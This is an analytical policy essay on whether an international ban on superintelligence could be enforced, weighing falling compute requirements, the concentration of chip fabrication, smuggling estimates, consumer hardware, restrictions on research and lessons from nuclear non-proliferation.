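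The opposing view is that no invention has ever greatly raised capability without more compute. Progress at the frontier has followed compute closely, and some important inventions have helped only at large scale. Ho thinks that if inventions that didn't need more compute existed, people would probably have found them by now, though he grants that much cleverer AI researchers might find what people have missed. Barnett notes that compute might also stay important if dangerous abilities come from running a model for a long time, because they might still require large clusters, which inspectors already watch.

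Neither side has decisive evidence. Even if brains need little compute, researchers may not soon find an algorithm that needs so little, though their failure to find one in decades of trying doesn't rule it out. Byrnes presents his view of the future as an expectation, in a piece about something else.

Byrnes thinks language models improve slowly once developers have found the main ideas, which would let a compute limit last a long time. He also thinks a new kind of AI could arrive that needs almost no compute, which would make the limit ineffective at once. That risk is better described as a yearly chance of discovery than as a steady fall in the compute needed. If the chance is 1% a year, a ban has about an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without such a discovery. At 5% a year, it has about a 36% chance. Nobody has a good way to choose between those numbers, and tracking the usual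 fall in compute needed wouldn't help, because the trend would look the same until the discovery. Barnett concludes that governments may not be able to tell when they have passed the point of no return, and recommends acting well before they think they are near it.

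## Whether chip production stays concentrated enough to control

A small company may one day be able to afford a training run that costs $1 billion now, but it will still have to get the chips from somebody. Supporters of a ban rely on this, because nearly all the computation used for AI comes from chips that a few firms make in a few very large factories. A government that controls those factories can decide who gets the chips, whatever they cost.

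The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short advisory brief, describes how governments can use this control, either by tracking where AI hardware goes or by requiring chips designed to enforce limits themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues would intervene when a factory makes a chip, when somebody distributes it, and when a customer wants to use it. All of these measures get much harder if the number of chip factories grows large.

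### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

Lithography machines use light to print the patterns for AI chips on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Lithography machines cost about $40 million each in 2009, according to Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, and an EUV machine costs several times as much.

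The next stage is fabrication, which takes place in factories called fabs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. EA Crux Project's *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, a wiki compiled from other sources, puts TSMC's share at 92%. The wiki's figure comes from a blog and depends on what counts as advanced, so it is only a rough guide. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other companies working near the leading edge. China's best manufacturer, SMIC, is a generation or two behind.

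A processor training a large model constantly moves numbers in and out of memory, so AI chips need a special kind called high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. The memory and processor must then be joined on a single base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC also does most of this work for AI chips.

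Chip design is less concentrated than manufacturing. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. None of these companies owns a leading-edge fab, so they pay others to make their chips. New designs can become important quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million Nvidia H100s and was twice the previous quarter's total. A regulator monitoring the fabs would see these chips even though they don't come from Nvidia.

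Manufacturers can't expand quickly even when customers want them to. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that his company's wafer supply, not electricity, limits AI. New fabs take years to build and need a lot of capital, and manufacturers are wary of expanding after the boom and bust that followed the pandemic. This delay would help a ban, because inspectors would have years of warning before a new fab produced any chips.

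In the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander argues that regulating these companies would be fairly ordinary. He compares Plan A's rules for chips with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and the pharmacies that buy from them register and accept inspections. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate, because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. He adds that the Trump administration imposed some of these controls in January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers now have to check who their customers are and have an outside laboratory confirm how powerful the chips are.

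### Why a cheaper chip doesn't mean a cheaper factory

If computation costs less each year, it may seem that the equipment for making it should cost less too. The opposite has happened. Branwen collected these figures for the cost of a new fab, in the money of the day:

| Year | Fab | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Typical new fab | $1.5 billion |
| 2007 | Typical new fab | $3 billion |
| 2010 | Typical new fab | $5 billion |
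| 2012 | TSMC's Fab 15 | over $9.3 billion |
| 2017 | Estimate for TSMC's next fab | $20 billion |
| 2028 | Planned TSMC fab for its "1-nanometre" generation | over $32 billion |

The cost of a chip factory rises about 21-fold in thirty years, or roughly tenfold after inflation. If hardware price-performance improved 1.3-fold a year over the same period, a dollar would buy about 2,600 times as many operations by the end. Newer factories cost more because smaller transistors need more precise machines and cleaner rooms, but they print so many more transistors that each operation costs less.

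This works only if the plant makes a very large number of chips. Let *F* be the yearly cost of owning the plant, *Q* the number of chips it makes in a year, and *c* what each chip costs in materials, labour and power. Then

cost per chip = *F*/*Q* + *c*

Suppose a company spreads the cost of a $32 billion plant over five years, so that *F* is $6.4 billion. The plant adds $640 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 10 million chips a year, and $64,000 if it makes 100,000. A small manufacturer therefore can't compete, and the more the plant costs, the more customers a manufacturer needs to justify building it.

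Experience adds to large chipmakers' cost advantage. Unit costs tend to fall by a fairly steady percentage each time a manufacturer's total past output doubles. Branwen cites research that found this pattern in about sixty areas of production. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, a company that has made a thousand times as many chips as a newcomer makes each chip for about a ninth of the newcomer's cost.

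Much of what a chipmaker learns is how to avoid defects. A chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin it. With 500 steps, about 61% of chips work if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, but only about 8% work if each succeeds 99.5% of the time. A newcomer that is almost as good at every step can still throw away most of its chips.

As a result, many companies have stopped making the newest chips. Branwen reports 20 manufacturers at the old 130-nanometre generation and five at the newer, finer 22 or 20 nanometres. A problem at a single plant can now affect the world's supply. In December 2010, the voltage at a Toshiba memory-chip factory dipped for less than a tenth of a second. The plant took two days to recover, and the world's production of that kind of memory fell by about 7.5% for the quarter.

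Forecasts of fab costs have often been too high, however. Under a rule of thumb known as Moore's second law, the cost doubles every three or four years, which implied $10 billion plants by 2003. A research firm found that a fab cost about $2 billion that year, no more than in the late 1990s, because each plant had become more productive. Branwen thought a leading plant might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, but the projected cost for 2028 is about a third of that. For production to stay concentrated, though, fabs only have to stay very expensive, and nothing in this history suggests that a small, cheap fab will be able to compete with the big ones.

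### A government can ignore the economics

These economics keep out companies, which have to sell their chips at a profit, but they are a much weaker barrier to a government that wants enough chips for one forbidden training run. At $64,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $6.4 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware in the most powerful AI supercomputer of March 2025, which Elon Musk's company xAI built, cost $7 billion.

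A government would have more trouble getting the machines and the skilled people. Branwen compares chips with nuclear weapons, where knowledge that engineers gain only through practice also matters. Countries that developed nuclear weapons late mostly built crude ones, even though the basic physics was widely known. He concludes that the most advanced technologies are much easier to suppress than old ones. But a country that wants to break a ban can get enough computing power by using a larger number of older chips.

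The A100 mentioned earlier shows that chips made with an old process can still handle large training runs. TSMC made it with a 7-nanometre process that went into production in 2018. A hundred thousand A100s running at full speed would perform 10²⁶ operations, about the scale of today's largest training runs, in roughly 37 days. They would use more electricity than newer chips, but this makes little difference for a single run. With chips a quarter as efficient as an H100, the electricity for 10²⁶ operations would cost about $8 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

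*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about commercial AI. If China's chips were only 25% as efficient as the West's, they would still be worth running where electricity cost less than a quarter as much. The post is about where data centres will be profitable, but a government determined to build superintelligence would accept much higher costs.

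Older factories matter more as algorithms improve. If a dangerous training run needs a hundred times fewer operations, it can use chips from an earlier generation, which more companies can make. Branwen's essay includes a count of 14 manufacturers at 90 nanometres and nine at 45, compared with a handful at the leading edge. Limiting only the newest fabs would therefore not be enough for a ban meant to last decades. Inspectors would also have to cover older plants, which make chips for cars, appliances and phones and are spread across more countries.

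No one is likely to hide a fab. A modern one can use 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity and takes thousands of tons of steel to build, and some contain more than 40 miles of pipes for purified water. Branwen contrasts fabs with illegal drug production, which can be done in a bathroom or a jungle laboratory, and says that even counterfeit electronics mostly come from legitimate factories. A state that decided to make forbidden chips would probably have to do it openly or in a plant that inspectors already knew about.

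### How far behind China is

When Branwen wrote in 2012, every leading fab was in the United States or an allied country. He expected this to change, since the designer of Loongson, a Chinese processor, predicted that his chips would match Intel's by about 2031. The Chinese government has since spent heavily on chipmaking, and the American government has tried to slow its progress. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China.

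SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips without EUV by printing patterns in several passes with older machines, which raises the chance of defects. The EA Crux Project wiki page *Compute & Hardware* says that only 20–50% of the chips Huawei gets from this process work, while TSMC has moved on to 3 and 2 nanometres. On Reserve's investment podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, Plan A co-authors Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean discussed China's lack of EUV machines and a widening gap in computing power. News reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and suggested that this might take until 2028 or 2030.

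Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. It also estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

These shares matter a great deal in a race, but enforcing a ban depends more on the absolute amount of computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At full speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 14 hours. In practice, the chips are scattered among many owners and used for other work, but China could carry out a forbidden training run with a small fraction of them.

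So China could be years behind in chipmaking and still have enough computing power to break a ban. Controls on machines and chips can keep it from winning a race, which is what Amodei wants them for. But if superintelligence turned out to need only a few times more computing than today's largest training runs, the controls would have to be far stricter and start much earlier to stop China from building it.

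Governments are also paying for new plants elsewhere. TSMC is building several in Arizona, and Japan is backing a new company, Rapidus, that aims to make 2-nanometre chips. The Arizona plants don't add a new manufacturer, and inspectors could visit them as easily as plants in Taiwan. But if the United States has leading-edge plants at home, no other country can deny it chips by stopping shipments from Taiwan.

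The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would normally allow members to sell each other AI chips, but it doesn't guarantee the same for chipmaking equipment, because a factory can produce chips for much longer than the few years a chip stays useful. A country could join the treaty, build up its own chip industry with other members' help, and then leave.

### Chips that have already left the factory

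Controlling new production does nothing about existing chips, and American export controls show how many can be smuggled. Since October 2022, the United States has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The median is within the range of 100,000 to 1 million that Scher and colleagues used, but the 90% interval extends higher.

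The smuggling estimate blends two others. One started with chips that left legitimate sellers, using indictments and newspaper investigations, and the other with the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Getting from there to a total requires guessing what share of smuggling is discovered. The central guess is about a quarter, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud find similar rates, and the range is 10% to 80%. Before any allowance for false reports, a 10% share would imply about 3 million smuggled H100-equivalents and an 80% share about 375,000.

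Two unproven cases make up about 90% of documented chip smuggling. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company, and reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. If most smuggling is on this scale, registering large buyers and inspecting their data centres would catch much of it. But prosecutors and reporters are more likely to find large cases than small ones, and newspapers also counted dozens of small dealers.

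Smuggling chips into China is also easier now than it would be if China joined a treaty and enforced it. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them openly. Under an enforced treaty, they would have to sell them secretly. If China stayed out, smuggling would probably resemble what happens under the export controls, and members could expect to lose about 3% of the world's chips, the smuggled share at the end of 2025.

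That share also implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of these at the end of 2025. Google, Meta, cloud companies and many smaller buyers had the rest. Ownership is spread widely, but most of the chips are in a limited number of large buildings. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview, Kokotajlo says that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. Equipment to verify how these data centres are used would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one.

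The remaining 1% would have been 220,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it grows with the total, so governments will miss more chips the longer they wait. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, projected 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and 1% of that would be a million.

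Chips do wear out, which might seem to solve the problem in time. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI chips typically last only a few years. But owners often retire a chip because a better one has arrived, and during a ban that stopped the supply of better ones they would have reason to keep the old ones running. Better algorithms would also make the survivors more useful. Suppose a fraction *f* of a hidden stock of *N* chips fails each year, and algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, the stock can do as much as

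*N* × [(1 − *f*) × *a*]ᵗ

chips could do at the start. The stock becomes less dangerous only if (1 − *f*) × *a* is below 1. If algorithms improve threefold a year, more than two thirds of the chips would have to fail each year. At 1.3-fold a year, 23% would be enough, which is plausible for chips under heavy use. Waiting for old chips to die therefore works only if the ban also slows research on algorithms to a crawl.

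### Phones, laptops and graphics cards

People own billions of phones and computers, and nobody could track them all. If people could link enough of them to train a frontier model, controlling AI chips would be pointless.

Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. He also says the largest successful training run spread over different sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used AI chips, not phones.

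A rough calculation supports the larger estimate. If 7 billion phones and computers are in use and each performs a trillion operations a second on average, then 5–10% of them (350 to 700 million devices) would have the raw speed of 350,000 to 700,000 H100s. In a hundred days at full speed they would perform 3 to 6 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 30 times as many as a run of 10²⁶ needs. But linked phones would lose most of their speed, plausibly 90% or more, because they have little memory and exchange data thousands of times more slowly than chips in a data centre.

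Phones are an unlikely way to break a ban. The chips already smuggled into China provide about as many H100-equivalents as 5–10% of the world's phones and computers would, and the smuggled chips work far better together. Alexander points out that no government could enlist that many devices in secret. A government able to enlist them at all would have much easier ways to get computing power.

Falling compute needs would reduce the required share of consumer computing power much more than growth in consumer hardware would. At current rates, Alexander writes, the world's consumer computing power would take until the mid-2030s to double, so that growth alone would only cut the required share to 2.5–5%. The table shows how many of today's devices it would take to match one of today's frontier models if algorithms kept improving at each of three rates discussed earlier.

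| Years from now | Algorithms gain 1.7× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350–700 million | 350–700 million | 350–700 million |
| 3 | 71–142 million | 13–26 million | 1.6–3.2 million |
| 5 | 25–49 million | 1.4–2.9 million | 45,000–90,000 |

At threefold a year, the share falls from 5–10% to 0.02–0.04% in five years. CNAS estimated in an older report that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years, which would cut the share to 0.005–0.01%. That would overstate the change, because part of the fall in cost comes from better chips, which help only people who buy new devices.

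Almost no private group could gather and coordinate a few million devices, but a government could. These figures also apply only to models as capable as today's. If superintelligence needs 3,000 times as much compute as today's largest runs, all the phones and computers in the world would fall far short with today's algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would take a little over seven years before 5–10% of those devices were enough.

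Decentralised training on AI chips is closer to being a problem. If the largest runs use about 10²⁶ FLOP, a decentralised run at 0.1% of that size uses 10²³ FLOP. That is ten times the amount that requires permission under MIRI's draft, and a tenth of the amount at which it forbids training. Even if decentralised runs did not grow, threefold yearly progress in algorithms would let a run that size match one of today's frontier models in about six years. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that the trend towards decentralised training could challenge key assumptions behind controls on computing power, but says export controls would still be useful. Restricting the supply of chips works wherever the chips are, as long as a run needs large numbers of them.

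Gaming graphics cards are a more serious concern than phones, because a good one can do arithmetic perhaps a tenth as fast as an H100. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concludes that a well-funded Chinese effort could assemble a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. A million would have the raw speed of about 100,000 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks if they worked together perfectly, which they wouldn't. Only a large organisation, probably backed by a government, could buy, house and power that many.

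Plan A would restrict or redesign consumer chips only if their production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level. Judging by the table, this seems to be the wrong warning sign, because by the mid-2030s better algorithms could have cut the number of devices needed for a dangerous run by a factor of thousands while production had only doubled. A regulator would do better to watch how much compute such a run needs.

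### Whom the concentration stops

Concentrated chipmaking is a very strong barrier to small groups building superintelligence. A small company or criminal organisation can't build a fab, so it would have to buy thousands of AI chips from a supplier that governments can regulate. This barrier lasts until a dangerous training run fits on the few chips that people may keep without monitoring, or on chips that governments never found. When that happens depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve, and hardly at all on what fabs cost.

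Most governments have no advanced fabs and would need ASML, TSMC and the memory makers to build any. Countries other than the United States and China received about 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022. If they hold the same share of the whole stock, they have roughly 4 million H100-equivalents. Some of them already have enough chips for a very large training run, so cutting off new supplies wouldn't stop them right away. Inspectors would have to monitor their existing data centres too.

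China and the United States are different because no supplier could stop either of them for long. China makes its own AI chips, though inefficiently, while the United States has fabs at home and its companies design most of the world's chips. Branwen thought it virtually certain that no country would bomb chip factories to delay AI, because the United States didn't attack the Soviet nuclear programme even when it was the only country with the bomb and expected the Soviet Union to get one.

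Branwen thought China was very unlikely to accept limits on chipmaking, because its government depends on economic growth and sees international agreements as tools of a system biased against it. He was describing China in 2012 and expected some of these attitudes to change by 2040. Plan A argues that China could agree because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. That incentive would weaken as China caught up in chips.

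## Extending a ban to chip progress and AI research

If falling costs would defeat a ban, governments could also ban whatever makes costs fall. One supporter argued for this in a 2026 online discussion about whether somebody could eventually train superintelligence on a laptop. If governments ever had to choose between total surveillance and stopping chip progress, the supporter said, they could stop chip progress. If better algorithms were about to make home computers dangerous, they could stop the research. The supporter thought the extended ban could last more than a hundred years and intrude on people's lives about as much as nuclear inspections do. Another participant pointed out that governments haven't even managed to ban new data centres, and asked why these bans would be any easier.

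Chips and algorithms pose very different problems for a ban. Chip progress happens in a few enormous, expensive facilities, while research on algorithms needs clever people, some computing power and a way to share results.

### Stopping chips from getting cheaper

In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), Gwern Branwen asked whether a world authority could slow Moore's law to delay brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which has made computing cheaper for more than sixty years. Such an authority could withdraw research subsidies, regulate or fine the industry or, in the extreme case, attack it, though Branwen didn't argue that anyone should.

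The authority could stop the research or stop the factories. Without research, manufacturers could still cut the cost of the chips they already know how to make, but the savings would soon run out. Suppose each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a chip by 20%, as in the earlier example, and a factory makes the same number of a new chip every year. Ten years after the first year of production, total output would have doubled about three and a half times, and the chip would cost a little under half its original amount. If research continued at recent rates, the price of computing would fall 14- to 35-fold over the same period. If research continued but the factories were gone, the knowledge would be almost useless, because people would have to make chips by hand in tiny batches.

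Branwen argues that the steadiness of Moore's law doesn't show it is unstoppable, because nobody has seriously tried to stop it. The American government paid for much of the research, first to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and later to help the economy. If chip progress had survived a nuclear war, or a legal assault like the one on file-sharing, that would be evidence that it is robust. He cites Ming China, which gave up its great ocean fleets, and Tokugawa Japan, which suppressed firearms, as proof that a determined government can abandon a useful technology. But each of those governments was deciding only for its own country, whereas stopping chip progress would take agreement between the United States, China and several countries that make chips and chipmaking machines.

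Strict rules for big factories might also scatter production among many small ones that are harder for inspectors to watch. Branwen thinks the advantages of size are too great for this to happen. Even if it did, small factories would make chips at a much higher cost, so the rules would still have slowed progress.

He finds some support in the hard-drive industry. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Until then, the price of storage had halved every year. Branwen expected that at this rate a 3-terabyte drive would cost about $50 in March 2012, but the cheapest cost about $200. By August 2012 the price was $150, and he predicted that it would fall to $38 within two years, but it fell only to about $90. The backup company Backblaze didn't get back to its pre-flood cost per gigabyte until September 2013.

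This matters because many people expect a pause to create an overhang, in which researchers keep improving their designs while factories are shut and progress leaps forward when the factories reopen. Hard drives showed no such leap after the floods, and the industry didn't disperse, since mergers left only three manufacturers. But the mergers may have kept prices high, and customers were switching from desktop computers to tablets at the time, so the floods probably don't explain the whole slowdown. Chip designers under a ban would also have a stronger reason to keep working in private than hard drive makers did.

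A freeze on chips could push developers to work harder on algorithms. Some people raised this worry in 2026 when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Others replied that algorithms improve partly because researchers have more chips to experiment with. One of them ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model with the growth in computing for training and experiments stopped at the start of 2027. In the model, the first AI able to do all of an AI company's programming arrived in 2039 instead of 2030, so the wait was about four times as long. When growth stopped at the start of 2029 instead, the wait rose only from about 1.2 years to 2.2.

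The model depends on an estimate, based on interviews and surveys, of how much extra chips help researchers. It also covers growth in computing overall, whereas a freeze on chip design alone would let companies keep buying more of the same chips. Still, the result suggests that a cap on chips would also slow progress in algorithms, and that an early cap would slow it much more than a late one.

### Closing the factories

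A freeze would leave existing chips and factories in place. Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, proposes getting rid of them. Governments would shut the most advanced chip factories and the companies that make their essential machines, and compensate the owners. They would also buy back AI chips, perhaps for much more than the chips were worth, to give people a reason to hand over any the authorities had missed.

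Krueger presents this as a way to avoid mass surveillance. He was responding to a documentary that offered a choice between "Lock It Down", with governments spying on everyone, and "Let It Rip", with terrorists free to build biological weapons. He argues that if the chips and factories didn't exist, governments wouldn't need to know what everybody was computing. They might need to watch people who used to work in the industry, in case some tried to start again in secret. He expects the need for surveillance to grow the longer governments wait, because AI chips will spread further and downloadable models will become more powerful.

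If he is right that no single person at TSMC knows how to make an advanced chip, former chip workers would be less of a threat than former bomb designers. The company's knowledge is spread across its whole workforce, and he says this is why Chinese attempts to steal it have failed. A few dozen engineers working together in secret would have only part of that knowledge.

The plan's biggest weakness is that the factories also make chips for uses other than AI. Krueger thinks reversing ten years of progress in AI hardware would take little from consumers except AI, because phones and laptops have hardly improved. A reader asked whether he meant to close TSMC entirely, since he seemed to expect the world to keep making phones and laptops. Another objected that medicine, finance and scientific research all depend on computing.

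*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the milder claim that governments could prevent new AI-chip facilities "with minimal impact on consumer hardware". That is easier to believe, because a factory makes whatever designs its customers send, so inspectors could refuse AI chips and allow phone chips. But a factory that makes advanced phone chips could switch to AI chips if the agreement collapsed. MIRI's estimate that a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild applies only if the factories are gone. A government therefore has to choose between sparing consumer hardware and making the ban slow to undo.

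Krueger admits that removing computing power gets harder with each older generation of chips, and chips with a ten-year-old design can still be useful to someone who buys enough of them and has better algorithms.

### Computers at home

Neither a freeze nor the closure of AI-chip production would deal with the billions of computers that people already own. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Plan A would give governments two options if the output of consumer hardware were on course to double. They could set up a cap-and-trade system, limiting total production and letting manufacturers trade permits, or they could require manufacturers to redesign their chips so that they can't train AI. They could also combine the two by capping ordinary chips but not redesigned ones.

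Alexander expects manufacturers to choose the redesign, in which case the cap would act as a temporary tax. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop or have to give one up.

He doesn't explain how the redesign would work, and it may be hard because training an AI consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which computers also do for graphics and many scientific calculations. Ban supporters suggest signed code as one solution. The chip would check each program for a cryptographic signature and refuse to run any that lacks one. The participant who wanted to stop chip progress would apply this to AI chips costing more than $1,000, and noted that iPhones, Android phones and game consoles already run only signed code.

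Nick Tarleton disagreed in the same discussion, replying that no law requires those companies to lock their devices and that anyone who wants an unlocked computer can easily buy one. He granted that little would change for most people if ordinary processors stayed unlocked and only a few chipmakers had to comply. One of Alexander's readers objected more strongly, saying that chips designed to control what people do with their own machines were exactly what he feared.

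The concession also leaves a gap, because unlocked processors get more useful for training as algorithms improve. Whether this matters depends on how hard the better algorithms are to find, a distinction Tarleton drew. An efficient way to train superintelligence on one computer might exist but take years of expensive experiments to find, in which case governments could stop the experiments and leave home computers alone. But somebody might find it mainly by thinking, with a few small tests. A limit on chips wouldn't prevent that, so to stop it governments would have to restrict either home computers or the people doing the thinking.

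The technical case for the second possibility again rests mostly on the brain. One participant also compared a future laptop, at perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a future training cluster at 10²³, which is a hundred million times faster. He didn't think it was crazy to imagine better methods closing that gap, but this was an intuition, not based on any known method.

### What the research ban would cover

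Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see three ways unrestricted research could break the agreement in MIRI's draft.

The first is steady improvement, which forces inspectors to look for ever smaller clusters. If the allowance of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents had to shrink threefold a year, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. If research were slowed so that the compute needed fell only 1.3-fold a year, this would take between ten and eleven years. Even a fairly successful research ban would therefore have to be followed by something else if the ban had to last fifty years.

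The second danger is a sudden jump in efficiency. The 2024 study of algorithmic progress estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a far larger reduction for large runs. Another 7.2-fold jump would cut a safe allowance of 16 chips to about two. The coalition might get no warning that its limits had become too loose, whereas steady progress would give it years of warning.

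The third is a different approach to AI that needs much less computing, which would make the agreement fail even if its limits on chips worked perfectly.

The draft agreement would make two kinds of research illegal. One is work that advances AI towards superintelligence, which initially means certain kinds of machine-learning research and could later include other approaches. The other is work that makes the agreement harder to verify. This would presumably include new ways to train over slow connections, since the draft relies on such connections to prevent secret training. Researchers could still build AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues hope the ban would do almost no harm outside AI, although they accept that it might have to be fairly broad within the field.

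That boundary would be hard to draw. The transformer was introduced in a 2017 paper on machine translation, which looks like the kind of application the draft wants to protect. To block it, a censor would have had to foresee that the method would eventually work for almost everything. Officials who allowed all useful tools would miss inventions like this one, but blocking every general improvement would stop a great deal of harmless work.

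Governments would check compliance through ordinary intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. The approved list of methods for medium-sized training runs would be another check. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large secret projects than small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a secret team has a 2% chance of informing on it in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 100 then has about an 87% chance of exposure within a year. A team of ten has an 18% chance, rising to 64% over five years. Random interviews are also more likely to reach large teams. If inspectors question 1% of researchers each year, they have a 63% chance of reaching at least one member of the large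 team and a 10% chance of reaching one of the small team, who might then lie.

So the method suits research that needs many people for a long time. It would work less well in a country whose government ran the secret project. Informers would face prison or worse, so the chance of any one person speaking up might be far below 2%.

The number of skilled people isn't fixed either. Students can learn the subject from textbooks and published papers, and AI systems may do more of the work. The draft is meant to stop AI before it can automate its own development. If it came into force after that point, a list of human researchers would leave out many AI systems doing important research.

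One of the main disagreements is whether governments would also have to police amateurs. The supporter who expected a ban to last a century was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, because independent researchers wouldn't build superintelligence any time soon. Critics replied that far more people want to work on AI than on nuclear weapons, so governments would have to restrict more speech. The supporter thought much of this difference came from the stigma attached to nuclear weapons, and that a world willing to ban AI research would probably stigmatize AI in a similar way. One participant suggested that students would stop signing up for the classes of a professor working on AI and colleagues would shun him, as they might if he left to sell cigarettes to teenagers.

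Stigma could do a lot to enforce a ban without any surveillance, though it would probably be weaker than the stigma against making a deadly virus. Another participant observed that a sensible person can easily come to believe that superintelligence would be wonderful, while almost nobody believes that about a pandemic.

### What the nuclear precedent supports

Both sides draw on the history of nuclear weapons, because governments did limit a technology that was becoming easier to build. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975. Nine have it today. Many more could have built one as the knowledge spread, so technical ability alone doesn't decide how far a weapon spreads. But several things besides controls on technology held the number down, including American promises to defend allies. Another was that many governments didn't want the bomb, whereas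 AI companies and their customers do want better AI.

Secrecy slowed the spread of gas centrifuges for perhaps fifteen years. Centrifuges enrich uranium with much less electricity than the older method and are easier to hide, and in 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research on them. The secrecy ended in the mid-1970s, when one engineer, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The delay was still useful, because the non-proliferation treaty came into force during it.

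Keeping existing designs secret is different from banning research into better ones. The supporter of a century-long ban claimed that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had heavily curtailed research into cheaper nuclear weapons. This overstates what the agency does. Its inspectors account for nuclear material and check nuclear sites, but it has no power to forbid basic research. Another participant replied that scientists everywhere seem free to do research that might one day make enriching uranium much cheaper.

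His example was using lasers to enrich uranium. A bomb needs a high proportion of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. A laser tuned to the right frequency can ionise the uranium-235 atoms and leave most of the others alone, and a charged metal plate then collects them. The American Physical Society (APS) described two decades of work on this in more than twenty countries. Most teams gave up because it was too hard, but physicists in Australia found a workable technique. A laser plant would use a fraction of the energy that centrifuges need, so a country could hide one more easily.

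The American authorities saw the danger but let the work go ahead. Slakey and Cohen warned in 2010 that an enrichment technology can become a greater proliferation risk as it becomes more efficient. GE Hitachi, which was commercialising the Australian process, stood to make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*, Raizen and Slakey debated the trade-off, and Raizen pointed to uses in cancer treatment, energy and new materials. The physicists' society petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make applicants assess the proliferation risk of their plants. The project got its licence in 2012. In a broadcast transcript published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Michael Goldsworthy of Silex, the Australian developer, called the licence a milestone and said he expected about a billion dollars in revenue from the first plant.

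Energy Daily also reported related research in Russia, India and China, and a warning by Ryan Snyder, a Princeton physicist, that newer laser methods might offer a path to nuclear weapons that was hard to detect. The participant in the online discussion remembered a book from the 1980s in which his doctoral adviser had written a chapter on laser enrichment. The chapter suggested future research and didn't mention any danger.

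The nuclear regime offers little evidence that governments can stop a line of research. Nobody has found a cheap way to enrich uranium at home, but the main reason seems to be that it is very difficult. AI algorithms have been much easier to improve, and by most estimates the compute needed for a given level of performance falls severalfold a year.

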